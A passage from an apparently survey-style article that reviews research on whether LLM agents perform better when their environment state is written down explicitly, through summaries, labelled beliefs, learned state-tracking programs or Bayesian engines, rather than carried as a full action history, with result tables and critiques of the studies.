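Some of the gap may close without any change to the model. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned random words to the cells of a grid and gave models a list of the words along a long walk through it. Unlike the agent in the key-and-door task, the models never saw the grid and had to infer its layout from the list. Their activations came to reflect that layout. But when they had to apply a rule such as "two steps down" to a new word, the open models were right only about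 40% of the time on a 4×4 grid. Some passed 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models did better on the original task but still weren't reliable.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, added solved examples before the question, taken from other grids with the words in different places. All nine models they tested did better. Probes could read the map equally well with and without the examples, but erasing the map from the activations did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, when the examples were present. So the examples seem to have made the models use a map they already had.

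The examples also moved the map to a different part of the activations. A probe trained on prompts with the examples decoded the map poorly from prompts without them. So if a probe stops working after the prompt changes, the model hasn't necessarily lost the state.

Training can help too. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies the "knowing-doing gap", a model's failure to act on knowledge it has. Reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning narrowed this gap in tic-tac-toe and in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Such training rewards the results of actions, so it can teach a model to use its knowledge as well as add to it. Developers train current reasoning models in a broadly similar way, which may be one reason the strongest models are more consistent.

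## Does it help to write the state down explicitly?

A model that has to work out the current state each time it needs it, and doesn't always use the result, might do better if the state were written in its context at every step. Developers have tried several forms of this, listed here from least to most explicit.

| Form | What the acting LLM reads | What keeps it up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every observation and action so far | Nothing, so the LLM works out the state at each step |
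| Free-text summary | A short paragraph instead of the history | An LLM, usually in a separate call |
| State line | The history, including a few labelled facts in each of its own replies | The acting LLM |
| Belief with stated confidence | Claims with labels such as "probable" | A second LLM |
| Program state | A structured record | Ordinary code |
| Belief engine | A probability for every possible state | Code that applies Bayes' rule |
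| Transition model | The state and the predicted results of possible actions | The environment supplies the state, and a small trained network makes the predictions |

Suppose a household robot has to put a mug on the desk. It has checked a countertop and a drawer, and has just found a mug on a shelf. Here is that moment in three of these forms. The last two are modelled on systems described below.

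| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Full history | Went to countertop 1 and saw a knife. Went to drawer 1, which was closed. Opened it and saw nothing. Went to shelf 1 and saw a mug and a vase. |
| Belief with stated confidence | The robot is at shelf 1: confirmed. It is holding nothing: confirmed. The mug is on shelf 1: confirmed. The desk is in this room: probable. What is in drawer 2: unknown. |
| Program state | location: shelf 1; holding: nothing; mug at: shelf 1; phase: pick up; searched: countertop 1, drawer 1, shelf 1; left to search: none |

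The program has emptied the list of places left to search because the mug has been found. It has also left out the knife, which makes the record shorter but means that a robot that later needs a knife will have to search again.

### Summaries, formats and maps

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) changed how the prompt described the state while keeping the model the same. It tested eight open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of game: Tower of Hanoi with three disks, Messenger (the agent fetches a message and delivers it while avoiding an enemy) and BabyAI (the agent finds objects and opens doors in a grid of rooms). All scores run from 0 to 1.

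They first replaced the full history with a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every step. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Hanoi: history | Hanoi: summary | Messenger: history | Messenger: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
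| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Seven of the eight models improved in Hanoi, four of them by a statistically clear margin. The prompt always shows the current position of the disks, so the history adds only old positions that can confuse the model. In Messenger, leaving information out of the summary does more harm. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named the nearby characters in its summary but left out how far away they were. In BabyAI, none of the differences was statistically clear.

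The summaries didn't reduce the total amount of text the system processed. The call that wrote each summary read the full history, so only the call that chose the action had a shorter input.

The researchers then compared formats for writing the state. The same position in Tower of Hanoi can be written as a sentence ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), a dictionary (`{"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []}`) or a matrix with −1 in the empty places. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 with sentences, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. Some models treated the −1 in the matrix as a disk.

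Wong and colleagues conclude that plain language is the most robust format and that structured formats mainly help models with more training on code. The evidence for plain language is good, but the claim about code rests largely on DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0.33 to 0.45 with the dictionary, which could be chance. Only one change of format produced a statistically clear improvement in either game. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.58 to 0.75 in Messenger when the sentences also gave the agent's own coordinates, but this change added information as well as altering the format.

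Maps made the largest difference. Some models used Visualization-of-Thought, which means they drew a map in letters and dots before choosing an action. In BabyAI, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.10 to 1.00 at picking up objects and from 0.40 to 1.00 at opening doors. An image of the scene had little effect, and the model scored 0.30 on both tasks. With maps, Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved from 0.24 to 0.68 at picking up objects but fell from 0.96 to 0.60 on the easiest navigation task. The smallest model often drew useless maps.

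A summary or map could help either because the model has it or because the model had to produce it. To separate these explanations, Wong and colleagues reran some tests with correct summaries and maps taken from the simulator.

| Model and task | Without it | The model's own | The correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, summary in Hanoi | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summary in Hanoi | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
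| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B, summary in Hanoi | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, map for picking up objects | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

The two kinds of help seem to work differently. In Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama gained most when they didn't have to write the summary. In the BabyAI task, Qwen gained a great deal from drawing a map but nothing from being given a correct one. Wong and colleagues infer that drawing a map makes the model reason about where things are, though they note that the correct maps may have had an unfamiliar layout. The map result comes from Qwen alone, since the other two models in that test hardly gained from either kind of map.

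### A few labelled facts in every reply

A model can also write down the state as part of choosing an action. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) extends ReAct this way. Before each thought and action, the LLM repeats the goal and fills in a few fields, such as its location, what it is carrying and where it has been. Worked examples in the prompt show it how. The full history stays in the context, and the method doesn't need a second LLM call.

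Across five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the average success rate rose from 58% to 66% in ALFWorld, from 23% to 31% in TextCraft (where the agent crafts *Minecraft* items) and from 26% to 28% in WebShop. The researchers' breakdown shows that the state line wasn't the main cause of the gain in ALFWorld.

| What the LLM writes before each action | ALFWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
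| Thought (ReAct) | 58% | 23% | 26% |
| State and thought | 58% | 34% | 18% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 30% | 18% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% | 31% | 28% |

In ALFWorld, nearly all of the gain came from repeating the goal, but the state line did help in TextCraft. It may also save steps. With GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, the full method averaged 19.1 steps, compared with 22.5 without the state. The state GPT-3.5 wrote in those runs was right 88% of the time.

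The ALFWorld average also depends heavily on one model. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 10% to 46%, while the changes for the other four ranged from −3 to +5 points. Qwen2.5 32B, which already solved 89% of tasks with ReAct, reached 90%.

### Claims with stated confidence

A state line presents guesses and observations in the same way. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Agent-BRACE* by splitting the agent into two copies of a small LLM. One copy, the belief model, maintains a list of short claims about the environment and marks each claim with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other copy reads the goal, the claims and the latest observation, but not the history, and chooses the action.

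The researchers trained both copies by reinforcement learning on one kind of text adventure and tested them on that kind and two others. The belief model also earned rewards for claims that an LLM judge found consistent and correct. The table shows success rates averaged over all three kinds.

| System | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained to act directly from its history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
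| PABU, which keeps a progress record and selected past steps | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only two labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with a frozen belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Free-text summary from a frozen model | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Agent-BRACE's headline gain of 14.5 points is for the smaller model, compared with the agent that acts from its history. PABU did slightly better than that agent, so Agent-BRACE's lead over the best alternative is 13.3 points. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 5.3 points, and Agent-BRACE did worse than the history-based agent in the cooking game (69.0% compared with 75.5%). In ALFWorld, it solved 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9%, but took about twice as many steps.

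Agent-BRACE beat the free-text summary by over 30 points, but not all of that gap comes from the labels. The summariser was frozen, whereas Agent-BRACE's belief model was trained together with the model that chose the actions. When both were frozen, the labelled claims still led by 11 to 12 points. The belief model also had help from initial training on GPT-5.4 mini's examples and from instructions about which kinds of fact to track. Without that help, the Qwen3-4B version averaged 69.3%, less than the agent that acted directly from its history.

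Singh and colleagues' measurements don't support their description of the learned beliefs as well calibrated. They turned each label into a probability and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over 14 steps, but giving every claim a probability of one half would score better, at 0.25. The poor score may be partly due to the conversion, which counts "unknown" as a probability of zero.

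### Programs that update the state

The belief model has to run at every step, and it can make a mistake each time. Chittepu and colleagues replaced it with a Python program, $\phi$, which computes the new state from the old state, the latest observation and the action before it:

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

The acting LLM receives the task and $s_t$, and the harness discards the history. To find a good program, the researchers looked for one with a high success rate $J$ and a low average number of input tokens $T$:

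$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \lambda\, T(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\phi) \ge 0.9\, J_{\text{full}}$$

Here $J_{\text{full}}$ is the success rate with the full history. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so 100 extra tokens count as much as five percentage points of success. The search goes like this:

1. It starts with a program that simply adds each step to a list.
2. An LLM changes one existing program or combines two.
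3. The agent attempts training tasks with the new program.
4. If success is too low or the state too long, an LLM compares these attempts with attempts that used the full history and identifies what was missing. The program then gets up to three repairs.
5. After five or ten rounds, the search returns the best program.

The researchers ran a separate search for each of ten task families, six in ALFWorld and four in ScienceWorld, which other papers call SciWorld. The acting model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attempted 254 new tasks three times each. As a control, the researchers also gave it only the most recent steps of its history, choosing the number of steps to match the length of the program's state. The table shows five of the ten families.

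| Task family | Input tokens: history | Input tokens: program | Success: history | Success: program | Success: recent steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: move an object | 281 | 82 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld: heat an object and move it | 555 | 172 | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| ALFWorld: move two objects | 430 | 402 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| ScienceWorld: classification | 395 | 169 | 43.8% | 45.8% | 41.7% |
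| ScienceWorld: forces | 394 | 412 | 63.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% |

The programs cut the input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. Overall success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so the researchers detected no change. The interval makes an average loss of more than about two points unlikely, but losses in particular families could still be larger.

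For two families (moving two objects, and forces), the search ended with a program that just keeps the last 40 steps, and it found no structured record that did better under its own scoring. In the other eight, the programs are 165 to 428 lines long and track things like where the agent has searched and which stage of the task it has reached.

To find out which facts the agent needed, Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time. Hiding the progress fields lowered success by 36.1 points, and hiding the record of places searched lowered it by 29.1 points. In the cleaning tasks, hiding which objects were already clean reduced success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. Hiding the goal fields had no measurable effect, since the prompt already stated the task. StateAct's goal reminder did help in ALFWorld, but with weaker models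 and longer contexts.

The proposal for seven explicit components, described earlier, predicted that agents with explicit models would behave more consistently even if they didn't complete more tasks. Success varied slightly less between runs with the programs than with the full history (a standard deviation of 0.7 points versus 1.0), but three runs are too few to give that difference much weight.

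### Exact beliefs and separate predictions

The programs above can record that a drawer is empty, but they don't calculate how likely it is that the robot overlooked something. Chattopadhayay and Halder built a module that calculates such probabilities, called the Belief-State Engine. It applies the two update steps given earlier and shows the LLM only the resulting probabilities.

They tested it with GPT-4o on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other costs 100. Listening costs 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After a single reading, opening the door that seems safe is a bad bet, with an expected value of

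$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

If a second reading agrees, the probability rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7. It therefore pays to listen again.

With the engine, GPT-4o usually listened again, and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it saw only the latest reading, it opened a door on its first turn every time and was right in 32 games. It did exactly the same when it had to describe its belief in its own words. The engine's advantage may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because GPT-4o with the engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 games in a later run. In a simulated attack on a network with 64 possible states, the researchers found no reliable difference between the three agents' scores.

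The study doesn't compare the engine with a full history. The abstract mentions six baselines and a replication with an open model, but the budget covered only the two baselines just described. The study didn't run the replication or the ReAct baseline, an agent that would have read its whole log. The engine also needs the environment's exact rules and probabilities in advance, which a coding or web agent doesn't have.

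Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, made only the predictions explicit. In their system, Hybrid-WM, the LLM already receives the true current state of a set of linked tasks, each marked as pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. A small network, trained on real transitions, predicts what each action would do. The LLM then chooses an action and makes its own prediction. If $A$ is the set of tasks that the LLM expects to change and $B$ is the network's set, their agreement is

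$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the LLM predicts that an action will complete "install" and activate "test" and "deploy", while the network predicts only the first two of these three changes. Their agreement is 2/3. When agreement is low, the LLM receives the network's prediction and can revise its own prediction or its action.

In a simulation of GPT-4o mini, Hybrid-WM succeeded in 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an LLM agent that replans after each step. The simulation also imitates how the model responds to corrections, so part of the benefit may be built into it. The real GPT-4o mini succeeded every time on the same four benchmarks, with or without Hybrid-WM, but adding Hybrid-WM reduced the share of wrong predictions about task status from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. In a separate live test on following links through a knowledge graph, success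 rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, although 79.7% of the status predictions were still wrong.

### Explicitness, shorter text or extra computation?

Replacing a history with an explicit state usually both shortens the text and supplies facts that another model or program has already worked out.

Shorter text seems to explain most of the gain in Hanoi, where the prompt already included the current position. It can't explain the results of the learned programs, because the agent that received only its recent steps had about as much text as the agent with the program's state, but its success rate was 10.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 13.9). A short context therefore works much better when it holds the right facts. But the full history also contained those facts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with the full history as with the program's state.

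Extra computation is the most likely explanation for the BabyAI maps, since only the maps the model drew itself helped. It may also contribute to Agent-BRACE's lead, because that system runs two models at every step and the history-based agent wrote no reasoning at all. But more text before each action isn't enough by itself, because a version of the history-based agent that learned to reason before acting did worse, averaging 45.3% with the smaller model and 54.2% with the larger one.

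The results in this section don't include a comparison with a strong reasoning model that has its full history and can use as many tokens for thinking as the explicit system uses to maintain its state. In the earlier experiment with locked log files, reasoning before each command removed most of Qwen3-8B's errors without a separate record of the state, so some of the gains in this section might be smaller against such a model.

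### Do the gains last as models improve?

None of these studies used the leading models of late 2026. Within the studies, the gains in success are mostly smaller for better models. In ALFWorld, StateAct added 36 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 3 for the 14B version and 1 for the 32B. Agent-BRACE's lead fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points with a stronger base model. Drawing maps is an exception, because it helped the largest vision model the most. That model could draw accurate maps and still had room to improve.

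Part of this decline comes from easy benchmarks, since an agent that already solves 89% of tasks can't gain 36 points. StateAct still raised Qwen2.5 32B's success rate in TextCraft from 31% to 40%. Explicit state may therefore still help on tasks that are hard for current models, but nobody has shown this for the strongest models.

The saving in text should last longer, because a log grows no matter how good the model is. The saving is small in ALFWorld, where the full history averages only 281 to 561 tokens and the programs save at most about 400 tokens per call. Chittepu and colleagues also tried a BabyAI task that can last 576 steps. By the last step, the full history had reached about 27,500 tokens, while the program's state stayed near 250. Using the program cut the average input by 95%, with no statistically clear change in success over 50 test episodes.

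### Explicit state or full history?

An explicit state is useful because its size is bounded and people can inspect it. A developer can read one of the learned programs, see which facts it keeps and test what happens without them. But a readable state can still be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, lost track of its own written description in larger environments. Wong and colleagues saw weaker models record that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stop because they treated the task as done.

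An explicit state should also make it easier to discard a false belief. When the robot puts down a mug, the program overwrites the field for what it is holding, whereas a log keeps the old line. None of these studies tested whether the agent would discard a planted false or outdated fact, so they offer little evidence on this point. Overwriting can also make an error harder to detect. The program for cleaning tasks marks an object as clean when it receives a message to that effect from the environment. If that message were false, the error would enter the record, and the agent would no longer have the earlier log to compare it with.

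The main argument for keeping the full history is that nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. That decision takes a lot of work. Finding programs for the ten task families took 5,948 practice episodes and 17.7 million tokens of LLM calls to write and repair the code. The programs also depend on the environments they were written for. The one for moving objects looks for phrases such as "you arrive at". If a new version of the game used different words, the record could stop updating without any error message. That risk is manageable in a text game but serious on the web, where pages change all the time.

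Keeping the full history also lets a better model use details that an older one would have ignored, whereas a fixed program discards them. However, the learned programs did carry over to one other model, Qwen-3.5-397B, whose success in ALFWorld was 1.5 points lower with them than with the full history (95% confidence interval −5.9 to +2.5).

Developers can combine a compact state record with the full log. A harness could give the model the record for routine decisions and keep the log on disk, for the agent to consult when an observation contradicts the record. StateAct combines the two more simply by leaving its state lines in the history, but this doesn't reduce the amount of text the model has to read. Wong and colleagues suggest summarizing the early steps and keeping the recent ones in full, but leave this to future work.
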